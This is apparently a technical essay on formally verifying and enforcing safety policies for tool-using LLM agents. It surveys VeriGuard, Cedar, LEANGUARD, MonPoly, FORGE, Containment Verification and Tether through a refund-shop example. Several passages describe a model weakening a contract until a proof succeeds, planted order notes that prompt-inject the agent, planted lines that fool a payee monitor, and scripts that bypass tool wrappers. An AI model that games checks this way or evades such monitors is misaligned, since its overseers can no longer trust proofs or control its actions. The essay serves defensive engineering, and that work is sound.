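Timeouts usually indicate a problem with the tool, or code that it handles badly. ETH Zurich recommends Z3 version 4.8.7 and warns that other versions may be much slower. The tool may never return an answer for a policy that uses decimal numbers. Before rewriting the rule, the developers should check the installed versions, try Viper's other back-end, and replace decimals with integers.

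The dangerous repair is to weaken the contract until the proof succeeds. VeriGuard's loop leaves room for this, since Miculicich and colleagues use the verifier's feedback "to refine the policy or constraints". Take the broken cap, which allows a refund whenever *T* < 100. Instead of fixing the code, the model could shorten the postcondition from `total + amount <= 100` to `total <= 100`. The verification condition becomes

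*T* < 100 → *T* ≤ 100,

which is true for every input. The verifier accepts the policy, the log records a successful proof, and a customer who has received 90 euros can still get 50 more. The edit is small and the new contract looks reasonable at a glance. Fixing the code and weakening the contract both remove the error, so a loop that stops at the first successful proof can end with either.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that puts the steps in a better order. A language model first writes the Nagini contract, and a separate prompt has it reviewed against the requirement. The model then writes code from the contract, which the prompt describes as "frozen", and a later repair prompt instructs it to return only Python source code. A developer should not rely on the model to obey these prompts, since a few lines of code can compare the contract before and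 after each round and reject any attempt that changed it. The same check should reject new specifications for external libraries, because Nagini assumes they are correct.

The policy code can also change after VeriGuard tests it, because the model that then adds the contract returns the complete function and could alter a line. After a successful proof, the developers should therefore remove the contract, rerun the tests on the remaining code, and deploy exactly that code.

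If several rounds fail against a frozen contract, the loop should stop and a person should take over. The contract may be wrong, but changing it changes what the shop has promised to enforce, so the new version needs the same review as the first.

In rare cases a verifier accepts a wrong program because of a bug in the verifier itself, so both the translation into the intermediate language and the back-end have to be correct. Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers*, point out that such bugs occur in practice even when the theory behind a tool is sound. They modified the 8,500-line program that translates Viper into Boogie, another intermediate language, so that each run also produces a proof that the translation is correct. The theorem prover Isabelle then checks this proof independently. The method worked for every program in their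 evaluation.

Their method does not yet cover a Nagini proof from end to end. It handles a subset of Viper that excludes loops, and it starts from the Viper program, so it would not detect an error in the translation from Python. Nagini's default back-end also does not use Boogie. A wrong contract is much more likely to harm the shop than a bug in the verifier, but the possibility of such a bug is another reason to keep running the tests on a proved policy.

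### Comparing two versions of a Cedar policy

Much of this effort comes from the freedom Python allows. Whether an arbitrary program finishes is undecidable, so no verifier can succeed on every correct Python policy, and a person may have to supply invariants and helper contracts. Cedar has no loops, so a program can translate a policy's condition directly into a formula without annotations from the policy's author.

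Cedar can also check policies against a schema, a description of the data that each request contains. Mondl and colleagues use ordinary code to generate the schema from the agent's tool definitions. If a rule refers to a field missing from the schema, it causes an error when the software loads the policy, instead of silently never applying.

For a policy already in use, the most helpful question is often what an edit has changed. Suppose the shop raises the daily limit to 150 euros for loyal customers, and a programmer extends the Cedar condition like this:

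```
when {
  (context.amount > 0 &&
   context.refunded_today + context.amount <= 100 &&
   context.destination == context.original_method)
  ||
  (context.loyal &&
   context.refunded_today + context.amount <= 150)
};
```

If *Old* is the condition before the edit and *New* is the condition after it, a solver can search for a request that satisfies *Old* but not *New*. Such a request would be a refund that the shop used to allow and now refuses. None exists, because the first half of the new condition is the old condition unchanged.

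In the other direction, the solver searches for a request that satisfies *New* but not *Old*. It should find some, since the shop wanted to allow more refunds. The programmer can exclude the intended ones, which are positive refunds to loyal customers, to the original payment method, with a new total between 101 and 150 euros. If the edit were right, no requests would remain. But the solver can still return a request to refund 50 euros to somebody else's card for a loyal customer with a total of 0, because the second half of the condition omits Rule B. That half also omits the check for a positive amount, so a "refund" of minus 500 euros would pass.

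This comparison needs no separate contract because the old version serves as the contract. It is convenient for small edits, but it doesn't catch mistakes carried over from the old version. Versions can also be compared in Python, and *VeriPy* includes this among its aims, but loops and strings are as hard to handle as in any other Python proof.

However, Cedar's analysis has to take the day's total as given, while a Python proof can include the function that calculates it. Cedar is the better choice for the refund shop's two rules if the shop expects to edit them often, because the same comparison can check each edit without a new contract. If a rule has to be written in Python, the team needs someone who can read a failed proof.

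## Proving rules about histories and the monitor itself

The proof for Rule A covers any total the policy receives, but the monitor has to compute that total from earlier refunds. If a bug stops the monitor from adding allowed refunds to the total, the policy receives *T* = 0 every time and allows one 100-euro refund after another. Nagini would still accept the policy, because the function itself contains no mistake.

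The shop needs a claim about the whole day, namely that the refunds to one customer never add up to more than 100 euros. Write *S* for the sum that has really gone out today and *T* for the total on the monitor's record. Leaving aside refunds that the bank returns, the developers can prove the claim by showing that *S* = *T* and *S* ≤ 100 hold at midnight and after every step of the monitor:

- At midnight, both sums are zero.
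- When the monitor refuses a refund, neither sum changes.
- When it allows one, the policy has checked that *T* + *amount* ≤ 100. Since *S* = *T*, the new value of *S* is at most 100 too. The monitor must then add the amount to *T*, so that the two sums stay equal.

With the bug, the third step fails because *S* rises and *T* does not. A proof about histories therefore either includes the code that keeps the history or assumes that code is correct.

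### Three operators for the past

LEANGUARD, by Sankar and colleagues, gives developers a small language for rules about earlier events. The basic pieces are predicates, which are yes-or-no checks on the proposed call, the trusted facts and the history. Three operators apply them to the past:

- PREVIOUS *p* means that *p* was true at the preceding relevant event.
- ONCE *p* means that *p* was true at some earlier event.
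- *p* SINCE *q* means that *q* was true at some earlier event and *p* has been true from then on.

Developers can restrict each operator to a time window. They can also give it a scope, so that it considers only events about the same person, conversation or resource.

Take an airline's rule that the agent may cancel a reservation only after looking up that reservation. Suppose the agent has made four calls so far:

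1. `lookup(A17)`
2. `lookup(B42)`
3. `change_baggage(B42)`
4. `quote_refund(A17)`

It now proposes a cancellation. The table shows the outcome for three possible reservations under three versions of the rule. Each version's scope is set to the reservation in the call.

| Condition for cancelling | `cancel(A17)` | `cancel(B42)` | `cancel(C30)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE lookup | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
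| PREVIOUS lookup | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No baggage change SINCE lookup | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The first version is the airline's rule. To check it for B42, the monitor keeps only events 3 and 2 and goes through them from newest to oldest. Event 3, the baggage change, is not a lookup, but event 2 is, so the condition holds. There are no events for C30, so the monitor refuses the call.

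PREVIOUS is too strict here because even a harmless refund quote for A17 blocks the cancellation. The SINCE version would suit an airline that doesn't want its agent to cancel based on outdated details.

Without the scope, the agent could cancel a reservation it has never looked up. It has looked up two reservations, so an unscoped "ONCE lookup" is also true for C30.

The three operators cannot add up amounts, but a predicate may examine several events at once. A developer could therefore calculate the total for Rule A in an ordinary Lean function and use the result in a predicate.

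### From rules to a decision

LEANGUARD has three kinds of rule. A permit places a call in a class that the agent may make at all. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, such as the earlier lookup. A forbid blocks a call outright. For a given call, let *p*₁, *p*₂, … be the permits that apply to it, *r*₁, *r*₂, … the requirements and *f*₁, *f*₂, … the forbids. The monitor allows the call exactly when

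(*p*₁ or *p*₂ or …) and (*r*₁ and *r*₂ and …) and (not *f*₁ and not *f*₂ and …) and *no error occurred*.

A call without a permit fails the first part, so LEANGUARD refuses it by default, as Cedar does. One permit is enough to pass that part, but LEANGUARD still checks every applicable requirement and forbid, so an extra permit cannot bypass the other conditions as a second `permit` can in Cedar.

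The last part makes the decision fail-closed. Suppose the shop refuses refunds on orders with a fraud warning, so a refund requires "not flagged" to be true. If the warning field is missing and the software treats a missing value as false, "not flagged" becomes true and the refund goes through. LEANGUARD records an error instead of "false", and any error in a relevant rule leads to a refusal. In NOMOS, a "forbidden" rule lets the call through when its data are missing.

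### What the LEANGUARD theorem proves

The program that evaluates these rules could contain a bug, such as examining events in the wrong order or measuring a time window from the wrong starting point. Sankar and colleagues therefore define the meaning of the language a second time, independently of the program, and prove in Lean that the two definitions agree.

Sankar and colleagues use LeanLTL, a Lean library for linear temporal logic, for the second definition. This logic normally describes the future, with operators such as "next", "finally" (at some later point) and "until". They arrange the history from the newest event to the oldest, so that a step forward in the logic is a step back in time. PREVIOUS then corresponds to "next", ONCE to "finally" and SINCE to "until". In the example, "ONCE lookup" for B42 becomes "finally lookup" over the sequence *change_baggage*, *lookup*.

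They first prove that, for every formula and every history, the program returns "true" exactly when the LeanLTL version holds. They then extend this proof to the combination of permits, requirements and forbids, and finally to the complete decision with its error condition. The resulting theorem is that whenever LEANGUARD allows a call, the call satisfies the temporal-logic meaning of the policy. A script rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

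The theorem holds for every policy in the language, so a developer who adds a rule gets the guarantee without writing a new proof. VeriGuard has to verify each policy function separately.

However, the theorem also holds for a wrong policy. If the developer forgets the scope in the airline rule, LEANGUARD will evaluate the rule as written and allow the cancellation of C30. To rule out such mistakes, the developer can prove a further theorem about the policy itself. Sankar and colleagues proved that the policy they used on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, allows a call only if it uses a tool with a reviewed description, has a valid grant for each of its effects and, where it needs approval, carries an unused confirmation.

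The theorem also takes the history as given. The missing update to *T* would not violate the theorem, because the monitor would still evaluate the rule correctly on the incomplete record. LEANGUARD reduces this risk by recording each call before the tool runs, but this protocol is not part of the temporal-logic proof.

### Checking recorded attacks with MonPoly

A correct evaluator is only useful if the history contains the events the rules refer to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests this on attacks that other researchers had recorded, using MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means rules can include time limits, such as "within the last 24 hours". "First-order" means they can refer to every object of some kind, as in "for every payee, a transfer requires an earlier approval for that payee".

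The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying data, switching off protections, committing money, sending data out, and controlling devices or settings. A program assigned each recorded tool call to a class by looking for keywords in the tool's name, and MonPoly then checked the resulting log. No agent ran during the study, so the figures measure only how often a rule would have raised an alarm.

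| Recorded runs | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1 per cent) |
| Harmless runs of GPT-4o in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3 per cent) |
| Attack chains in STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8 per cent) |

STAC is a collection of attacks that combine individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence. In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7 per cent it came at that call. A live monitor could therefore have intervened in most of these attacks.

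But the monitor raises an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, so a shop could not use it to block calls automatically. This happens because each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, and the user cannot approve anything later. Every payment therefore counts as unapproved, and the temporal rule does no more than a list of risky tools would.

A better monitor would not have helped. The researchers also ran the STAC log through VeriMon, a version of MonPoly's core with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, and through DejaVu, which uses a different method. All the monitors flagged the same 347 chains.

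The keyword step, which no proof covered, caused errors. For example, the keyword "ack", meant to detect acknowledgements, also matched unrelated Slack tools, so the log contained approvals that nobody had given. Correcting this and a second mistake raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

Testing rules about approval requires conversations in which a user can approve something. The study found explicit permission before the first change in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, but before the harmful step in only 0.6 per cent of STAC chains. None of the three attack collections it examined had real timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to demonstrate time limits, such as consent that expires after 24 hours.

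### When an attacker can write the history

The study's more specific rules used information that the recordings did contain. One of them raises an alarm when

transfer(*p*) and not ONCE known_payee(*p*),

that is, when the agent sends money to a payee *p* who has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. In the banking runs, the general payment rule had flagged 79.2 per cent of successful attacks and 44.0 per cent of harmless runs. The payee rule flagged 70.0 and 24.0 per cent. There were only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs in this comparison, but the improvement also appeared in a larger set of 700 harmless runs from many models, where the payee rule removed 75 false alarms.

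The program was precise but could be fooled, because it counted a payee as known if the account number followed a label such as "recipient:" in earlier text, and an attacker can write such a line too. When the researchers planted one line with the attacker's details in each flagged run, the alarm disappeared in 94 per cent of the 403 banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99 per cent of 203 runs. The planted line works directly on the monitor, so the attack doesn't have to fool the language model a second time.

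To fix this, the researchers accepted a payee only from the answer to a lookup the agent actually made. The planted lines then had no effect, and detection and false-alarm rates did not change. The weak and strong versions of the rule are indistinguishable on clean recordings, so developers have to test with an attacker who knows how the monitor works.

The remedy fails if the attacker can fake a lookup or controls the tool that answers it. A genuine answer can also contain text from an attacker. In the refund shop, looking up an order returns the customer's note along with the payment record, and an attacker could write "original payment method: card_7777" in the note. The monitor should therefore read the database field itself and never search the text of the answer.

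### Following the influence of data

An ordinary history shows what happened before an action but not what influenced it. This matters for the rule against sending customer data outside the company. The strict version from earlier forbids all outside email once the agent has read a customer record, even if the email is unrelated to that record.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor that stores the history as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. A rule for the refund shop might look like this, with `:-` meaning "if":

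```
tainted(X) :- customer_text(X).
tainted(X) :- influenced_by(X, Y), tainted(Y).

private(X) :- customer_record(X).
private(X) :- influenced_by(X, Y), private(Y).

deny(X) :- outside_email(X), tainted(X), private(X).
```

The last line blocks an outside email if both untrusted text and private data may have influenced it. Suppose an order note asks the agent to send a customer's address to an outsider. The agent reads the note and the customer's record, writes a summary and proposes to email it. The note is tainted, so the second line marks the summary as tainted, then applies again to mark the email as tainted. The "private" label passes from the customer's record to the email in the same way. The rules can apply to their own results, so they work however many steps lie between the note and the email.

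FORGE cannot determine which parts of a language model's input the model used, so it assumes that everything in the conversation so far may have influenced each new message. For a single agent with one long conversation, this comes close to the simple rule that bans outside email after any private read. The graph is more useful when several agents work at once. If one agent reads customer records while another emails a supplier, a chronological log shows the read before the email, but the graph has no path between them, so the email can go out.

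Extra arrows cause false refusals, and missing arrows prevent the rules from accounting for a real influence. False refusals can stop agents from completing much of their ordinary work. On AgentDojo, agents completed 33.2 per cent of their ordinary tasks when FORGE applied a strict policy that blocked consequential calls after any contact with untrusted text. They completed 62.5 per cent under a second policy, which was based on whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from. Attack success stayed below 1 per cent under both policies.

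Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE enforces its policy "by construction" if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts and arrows describe the run faithfully. The guarantee then follows from the design, because the monitor evaluates the rules before releasing any action and never releases one that they deny. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker than a machine-checked proof of the software, because the software could still contain a bug. Palumbo and colleagues also note that the graph may be incomplete when a monitored function starts several tasks in parallel and those tasks send messages that FORGE has not yet recorded.

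Datalog also has no built-in notion of time, so the developer has to handle timestamps by hand to write a daily limit like Rule A.

### Proving the framework for every possible output

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, goes furthest towards proving the monitor itself. It describes the agent framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The framework is the software that takes the model's output, carries out the requested action, updates the state and calls the model again.

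The Dafny program represents the language model as a function with no body. The function's declaration specifies only that it returns a value of type "action", so the proof must hold for every such value. The proof therefore covers a confused model, a model controlled by an attacker, and a far more capable future model. Verification researchers call this technique havoc.

Moon and Varshney present this independence from the model as the main difference from other safety methods. But LEANGUARD's theorem doesn't depend on the model either, because it applies to any proposed call. The more important advance is that the Dafny proof covers the step from a decision to an outside effect and the update of the state. The refund monitor went wrong because it was missing that update.

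The proof works by refinement, which means showing that a detailed program behaves like a simpler model. For the refund shop, the simple model could keep one number per customer, the day's total. The detailed program might instead keep a list of refund records. The two states match if today's records add up to the number. The developers then have to prove four things:

1. The simple model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
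2. The two start in matching states, here an empty list and a total of zero.
3. For every step of the detailed program, the simple model has a step with the same action and a matching outside effect, after which their states match again.
4. Whenever the step of the simple model obeys the policy, the matching step of the detailed program obeys it too.

Every run of the detailed program therefore obeys the policy, whatever actions the LLM chooses. By points 2 and 3, for any such run the simple model has a run with the same actions that matches it step by step. Each step of the simple model's run obeys the policy by point 1, so each step of the original run does too, by point 4.

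The missing update would make this proof fail at point 3. After a refund of 100 euros, the simple model's total is 100, but the detailed program's list is still empty. The states no longer match, so Dafny rejects the proof.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which developers build an agent from connected steps. Their version has four kinds of action, and they proved three rules for it:

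- The agent reads files only inside its assigned folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a set number of steps.

Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the agents Moon and Varshney tested. Its compiler then turned the proved code into Python. Because the proof applies only to the Dafny model, they also ran the Python version on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

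These rules are simpler than the refund shop's. If the shop put its refund tool on the approved list, the second rule would allow a refund of 5,000 euros to a stranger's card. The method can handle rules about amounts and running totals, but the shop would have to write and prove that stronger policy.

Language models wrote most of the specifications and proofs, which led to a failure in one case. A test agent was allowed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had no field for documents. A model that had seen the agent's code left the template's list of tool calls permanently empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because there were no recorded calls, and the document reads went unchecked. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks, and the proof succeeded.

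A model that had not seen the code used the tool-call field to represent documents, and its rule did restrict them. Hiding the code from the specification writer therefore helped here, although the main purpose was to prevent specifications that merely repeat what the code does. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each safety rule applies to at least one reachable situation.

### Which rules a framework can enforce

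Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if the framework can decide it from the action, its arguments, the outside effect and the recorded state. Rules A and B qualify, as do bans on deleting certain files or contacting unknown servers. A ban on untruthful or manipulative emails does not qualify, because somebody would have to interpret the text.

The guarantees also depend on how the tools are designed. A tool such as `refund(order, amount, destination)` exposes everything Rules A and B need. A tool that runs any shell command exposes only a string, so the framework can't use the action type to distinguish a command that lists files from one that deletes them. Moon and Varshney conclude that developers get the strongest guarantees from a small set of narrowly defined actions. A small set also keeps the proof manageable, because each action type adds cases. They have not yet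 tried the method on a framework with dozens of action types.

### Choosing how much to prove

The refund shop can probably avoid verifying an entire framework by having the policy function return the new total along with its answer. The function's contract can then require the new total to be *T* + *amount* after an allowed refund and *T* after a refusal. The proof then covers the update, and the remaining code stores the new total and supplies it for the next call. That code must also handle two refunds arriving at once, which could otherwise both be checked against the old total.

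A shop with many rules about the order of actions would gain more from LEANGUARD's approach, because one theorem covers all the rules it might add later. A company with several agents that exchange private data needs something like FORGE's graph, even though the guarantee behind it is less rigorous.

| Approach | What is proved | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for one function, as in VeriGuard | The function meets its contract for every permitted input | The contract, the verifier, and the code that supplies the inputs and acts on the answer |
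| LEANGUARD, by Sankar and colleagues | Every allowed call satisfies the policy's temporal-logic meaning, for any policy and history | The rules, the recorded history and facts, Lean, and the interception of every call |
| VeriMon, as used in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | The monitoring algorithm evaluates formulas correctly | The formula, the log, the sorting of calls into classes, and the software that acts on an alarm |
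| FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues | No machine-checked proof; enforcement follows from the design | The rules, the arrows in the graph, the Datalog engine, and the interception of every action |
| Containment Verification, by Moon and Varshney | The framework's steps, state updates and modelled effects obey the policy for every action | The policy, Dafny and its compiler, the code that turns model output into actions, and the absence of effects outside the model |

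## Checking each proposed action at run time

Every approach in that table relies on unproved software to intercept the refund call, look up the facts, pass them to the policy and act on the answer. A mistake in any of these steps can send out a forbidden refund even if the policy is correct.

### One refund from proposal to outcome

Take a customer who has already received 60 euros today. The agent proposes

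`refund(order=5127, amount=40, destination=card_0931)`

In LEANGUARD, by Sankar and colleagues, such a call goes through six stages:

1. The host, which is the software that runs the agent, receives the proposed call and holds it back from the refund tool.
2. An adapter, a piece of code written for the shop's own systems, takes a snapshot of the facts. It reads the payment record and the day's total, and computes a revision, a short fingerprint of the data on which the decision depends.
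3. The policy decides. The new total would be exactly 100 euros and the card matches, so it allows the refund.
4. The monitor records a dispatch reservation for the 40 euros and then calls the refund tool.
5. The payment provider moves the money.
6. The monitor records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown.

LEANGUARD's admission theorem covers the decision but not the adapter, which can have ordinary bugs. On τ²-bench, adapter faults involving price precision caused 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls. Because the monitor is fail-closed, such a fault blocks a customer's request instead of letting an unchecked call through.

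### Where to put the monitor

The shop can intercept calls in three places, and each leaves something out.

| Position | What the monitor can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's software | The tool's name and arguments, and the conversation | Any route to the same service that does not use the wrapped tool |
| A gateway, which is a separate server between the agents and the services they use | Requests from every agent that goes through it | Files and programs on the agent's machine, and the conversation unless the host passes it on |
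| The operating system of the agent's machine | The files, programs and network connections of every command | The business meaning of a request, such as the amount of a refund |

Suppose the refund assistant also has a tool that runs scripts, and the password for the payment provider is in a file on the same machine. A note planted in an order could get the agent to write a script that reads the password and pays out 5,000 euros directly. A wrapper around `refund` would not intercept this payment, because the agent never calls `refund`. A monitor in the operating system would detect the script opening the password file and contacting the payment provider, but it could not read the amount from an encrypted connection.

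The shop can prevent this by keeping the password only on the gateway, so a script on the agent's machine cannot log in to the payment provider. The gateway is also a good place to keep the day's total, because two assistants with separate wrappers and totals could each refund 100 euros to the same customer. If the agent has to run scripts for other reasons, it still needs a check on its files and network connections.

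### Filling in the policy's inputs

The policy needs an amount, a destination, a payment record and a total. In VeriGuard, a language model extracts such inputs from the agent's data at run time. Miculicich and colleagues chose a model because the data may be unstructured and fixed extraction code would make the system less flexible. Using a model is convenient for experiments with many different agents but risky for payments.

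Suppose the agent's call gives the refund amount as the text "1.000 euros", which means one thousand euros in German notation. The language model reads the point as a decimal point and passes the number 1 to the policy. The customer has received nothing today, so the policy allows the refund. The German payment software reads the same text as one thousand and pays out 1,000 euros. The proof still holds because the policy returned the correct result for the input it received, 1 euro.

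The shop can prevent this by converting the amount only once. The host turns it into a whole number of cents, rejects any text it cannot convert unambiguously, and gives the same number to the policy and the refund tool. The agent may still ask for the wrong amount, but the policy checks the same amount that the shop pays.

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) gives some idea of how often extraction goes wrong. The method trains language models to follow explicit rules, using another model to convert their written answers into structured records that ordinary code can check. Ball reports that better extractors reduce the extraction error from 11.4 to 3.2 per cent, and that each percentage-point drop in extraction error is associated with a drop of about 0.8 percentage points in the trained models' rule violations.

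These figures come from the company that developed CAPE and concern training data rather than live tool calls, so they do not predict the error rate for refunds. If the lower rate applied to refunds, the extractor would misread about 32 of every 1,000. Many of those errors would not change the decision, but an attacker could search for wordings that do.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies its rules to a record with eight fields, including the action, the data and the recipient. Code can fill in some fields, and a language model fills in those that require reading ordinary text. The model must answer "unknown" if the text does not determine the answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this parser may make errors and that their guarantees apply only after it has finished.

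One of their example rules blocks sending confidential data to an external recipient. If the parser labels an outside address as internal, the rule doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to an "unknown" recipient either, since "unknown" is not "external". A fail-closed version would block sending the data unless the recipient is known to be internal.

NOMOS and LEANGUARD avoid most extraction by taking the arguments from the structured call. For the other facts, Yu and colleagues' NOMOS uses only real tool results and the user's messages, which it collects during the conversation, and never the agent's own claims. It can therefore decide without another query, but a fact from an earlier tool result may be out of date. LEANGUARD takes a new snapshot of the database before each decision, so its facts are more recent, but somebody has to write an adapter for each system.

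For the refund shop, the sources could be:

| Input | Trusted source | Unsafe source |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and destination | The structured call, with the same values going to the policy and the tool | A model's reading of the chat |
| Original payment method | The field in the payment record | The text of an order note |
| Total refunded today | The monitor's history, including reservations | The agent's summary of earlier refunds |
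| Date | The server's clock, set to Berlin time | A date mentioned in the conversation |
| Customer's approval | A confirmation screen that the agent cannot operate | The agent's statement that the customer agreed |

### Two refunds at the same time

Facts from a trusted source can still be out of date by the time a refund goes out. Suppose a customer who has received nothing today opens two chats, and the agent in each proposes a refund of 60 euros at almost the same moment. Both checks read *T* = 0 and pass, because 0 + 60 ≤ 100, so the customer receives 120 euros.

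LEANGUARD's dispatch reservation addresses this problem. After allowing one refund, the monitor adds 60 euros to the customer's total before it contacts the payment provider. The check in the other chat then reads *T* = 60 and refuses the second refund, because 60 + 60 is more than 100.

This only works if no other check for the same customer can run between reading the total and writing the reservation. The shop can ensure this with a database lock. The monitor locks the customer's record, reads *T*, runs the policy, writes the reservation and releases the lock. It doesn't have to keep the record locked while the provider processes the payment, because the reservation already counts towards the total. On DTap, Sankar and colleagues use a simpler and stricter rule, which refuses a call while an earlier one is unresolved.

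Reservations also help when the payment provider doesn't answer. Suppose the connection breaks after the monitor has requested a 60-euro refund. The money may or may not have gone out. If the monitor treated the refund as failed and removed it from the total, the agent could send it again, and the customer might receive 120 euros. LEANGUARD keeps the reservation and does not retry the call automatically.

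This fits the shop's decision to subtract a failed refund only after the bank reports the failure. But a customer whose refund never went out has to wait until somebody checks with the provider.

### Approvals that cover one action

Some actions also need the customer's approval. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped on τ²-bench, 338 were changes that the customer had not confirmed.

A "yes" in the chat is weak evidence of approval, because it may be unclear what the customer agreed to. In LEANGUARD's protocol, the host creates a proposal that fixes the action, its arguments, the resource it affects, the revision of the data and the details that the customer sees. After the customer confirms the proposal, the monitor accepts that confirmation only once, and only for a call that matches the proposal.

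Suppose the customer confirms a refund of 40 euros to card_0931. The agent cannot use this approval to send 40 euros to a gift card, because the destination differs. It cannot send the refund twice either, because the first dispatch uses up the approval. If an employee puts a fraud warning on the order before the agent makes the call, the revision changes and the approval no longer matches, so the agent has to ask again. For sensitive actions on DTap, approvals also expire after ten minutes.

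The protocol needs a confirmation screen that the agent cannot operate. Sankar and colleagues had no real customers in their τ²-bench tests, so a separate language model simulated the screen from the proposal, the dialogue and the completed tool calls. The model sometimes produced wrong approvals, including one that did not preserve the customer's payment limit. The admission theorem covers whether a matching, unused approval exists in the records, but not whether a customer gave it. A shop that infers approvals from chat messages has the same weakness, so a button is safer, even if customers find the extra click annoying.

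### When the call does not show its effects

A call such as `run("python report.py")` gives the policy little to check, because the script might create a report, delete the customer database or upload it to another server.

LEANGUARD refuses calls whose effects it cannot determine. On DTap it refused 5,792 such calls, including 2,728 general shell commands and 835 stock-market orders without a price, for which the amount the agent would spend was unknown. Refusing these calls is safe, but a coding agent that can't run shell commands is of little use.

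Tether, by Sistla and colleagues at Google, runs the command first and then decides whether its effects may become permanent:

1. A component called Isolate runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. The Linux tool strace records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open files, write data or use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
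3. Isolate translates this record into abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, including reading, copying and uploading a file.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks each abstract action against the policy and keeps a sensitivity label for every file.
5. If the policy allows all the actions, Isolate applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to api.github.com but must not send out the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report with the inventory, and then runs the upload command again.

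| Command | Abstract action | Label of the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload from the report to api.github.com | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from the inventory to the report | Changes from Public to Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | Upload from the report to api.github.com | Sensitive | Refuse |

A filter that checks only the command's text could not tell the two uploads apart. The label also follows the data through any number of copies, so the agent can't get around the rule by copying the inventory to a temporary file first.

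Isolate cannot trace individual bytes through a program. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats this as a copy, even if the output has nothing to do with the input. If the program has read several files, the output receives the highest of their labels. When a command prints a file to the screen, the text enters the language model's context, so the monitor also updates a label for the agent:

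*agent's label* := max(*agent's label*, *file's label*)

Any file that the agent later writes from its context receives at least this label.

### What Tether proves

Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules for coding agents and proved seven safety statements about it in Lean. The statements hold for every sequence of allowed actions, however long. A language model attempts each proof, and Lean checks it.

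One statement is that secret data never enters the agent's context. Part of the argument uses only the labels, which run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Suppose the agent's label starts at Sensitive or lower. Reading a file and receiving data from the network are the only abstract actions that can raise it, and the policy allows them only if the data's label is also at most Sensitive. The maximum of two such labels is at most Sensitive, so no allowed action can raise the agent's label to Secret.

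The developers also proved general facts about the policy language, for instance that a refused action changes no labels and that adding a permissive rule cannot override an existing rule's refusal.

All these proofs start from the abstract actions. If Isolate misses a copy, the label on the new file may be too low, and the monitor may correctly apply the policy to a wrong record. The developers tested Isolate by generating random chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew. They carried out each operation with a randomly chosen Linux mechanism and compared Isolate's result with the expected one.

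They also had an agent attack the system. The agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether, as the developers fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file a second name. But the tests covered only ten tasks, and Anderson's warning about tiger teams also applies.

### What Tether misses

In recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that were within its scope and interfered with 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent). A run was within scope only if every action took place in the foreground and had effects that Tether modelled. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on traces from these benchmarks, so it would probably do worse in a new environment.

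Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from reads of sensitive or secret files. For example, a command such as `grep -r` that searches a whole disk opens every file, including secret ones unrelated to the task, and Tether then treats the agent as if it had read them. Another 50 were edits to protected files that the task had not asked for. Refusing such an edit or asking the user about it is reasonable.

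Tether cannot track effects inside a database or in a process that keeps running after the command has finished, although a stricter policy can block both. It also blocks some ways of transferring data that bypass the usual system calls. The proxy can decrypt secure web traffic only for the simulated services in the tests, so ordinary use would need an additional component.

Some attacks also cannot be detected from system calls alone. An agent that is allowed to edit a source file can insert malicious code using the same system calls as for a useful change. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other would need a language model to inspect the content.

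Isolate can discard a script's changes to files, but it cannot recall a network request. The proxy releases a request once the policy has allowed the actions up to that point, so if the script then tries something forbidden, the earlier request has already reached the other server.

Tether would be a poor way to enforce Rule A because its abstract actions include the host that receives the data but not the amount of a refund. If the refund assistant needs a shell, the shop could use Tether to block the shell's access to the payment provider and allow refunds only through the refund tool.

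### How long a check takes

A compiled rule such as Rule A consists of a few comparisons. Yu and colleagues report times in microseconds for NOMOS, but these cover only the decision. A monitor that first fetches current data must also wait for the database, which will usually take longer than the comparisons.
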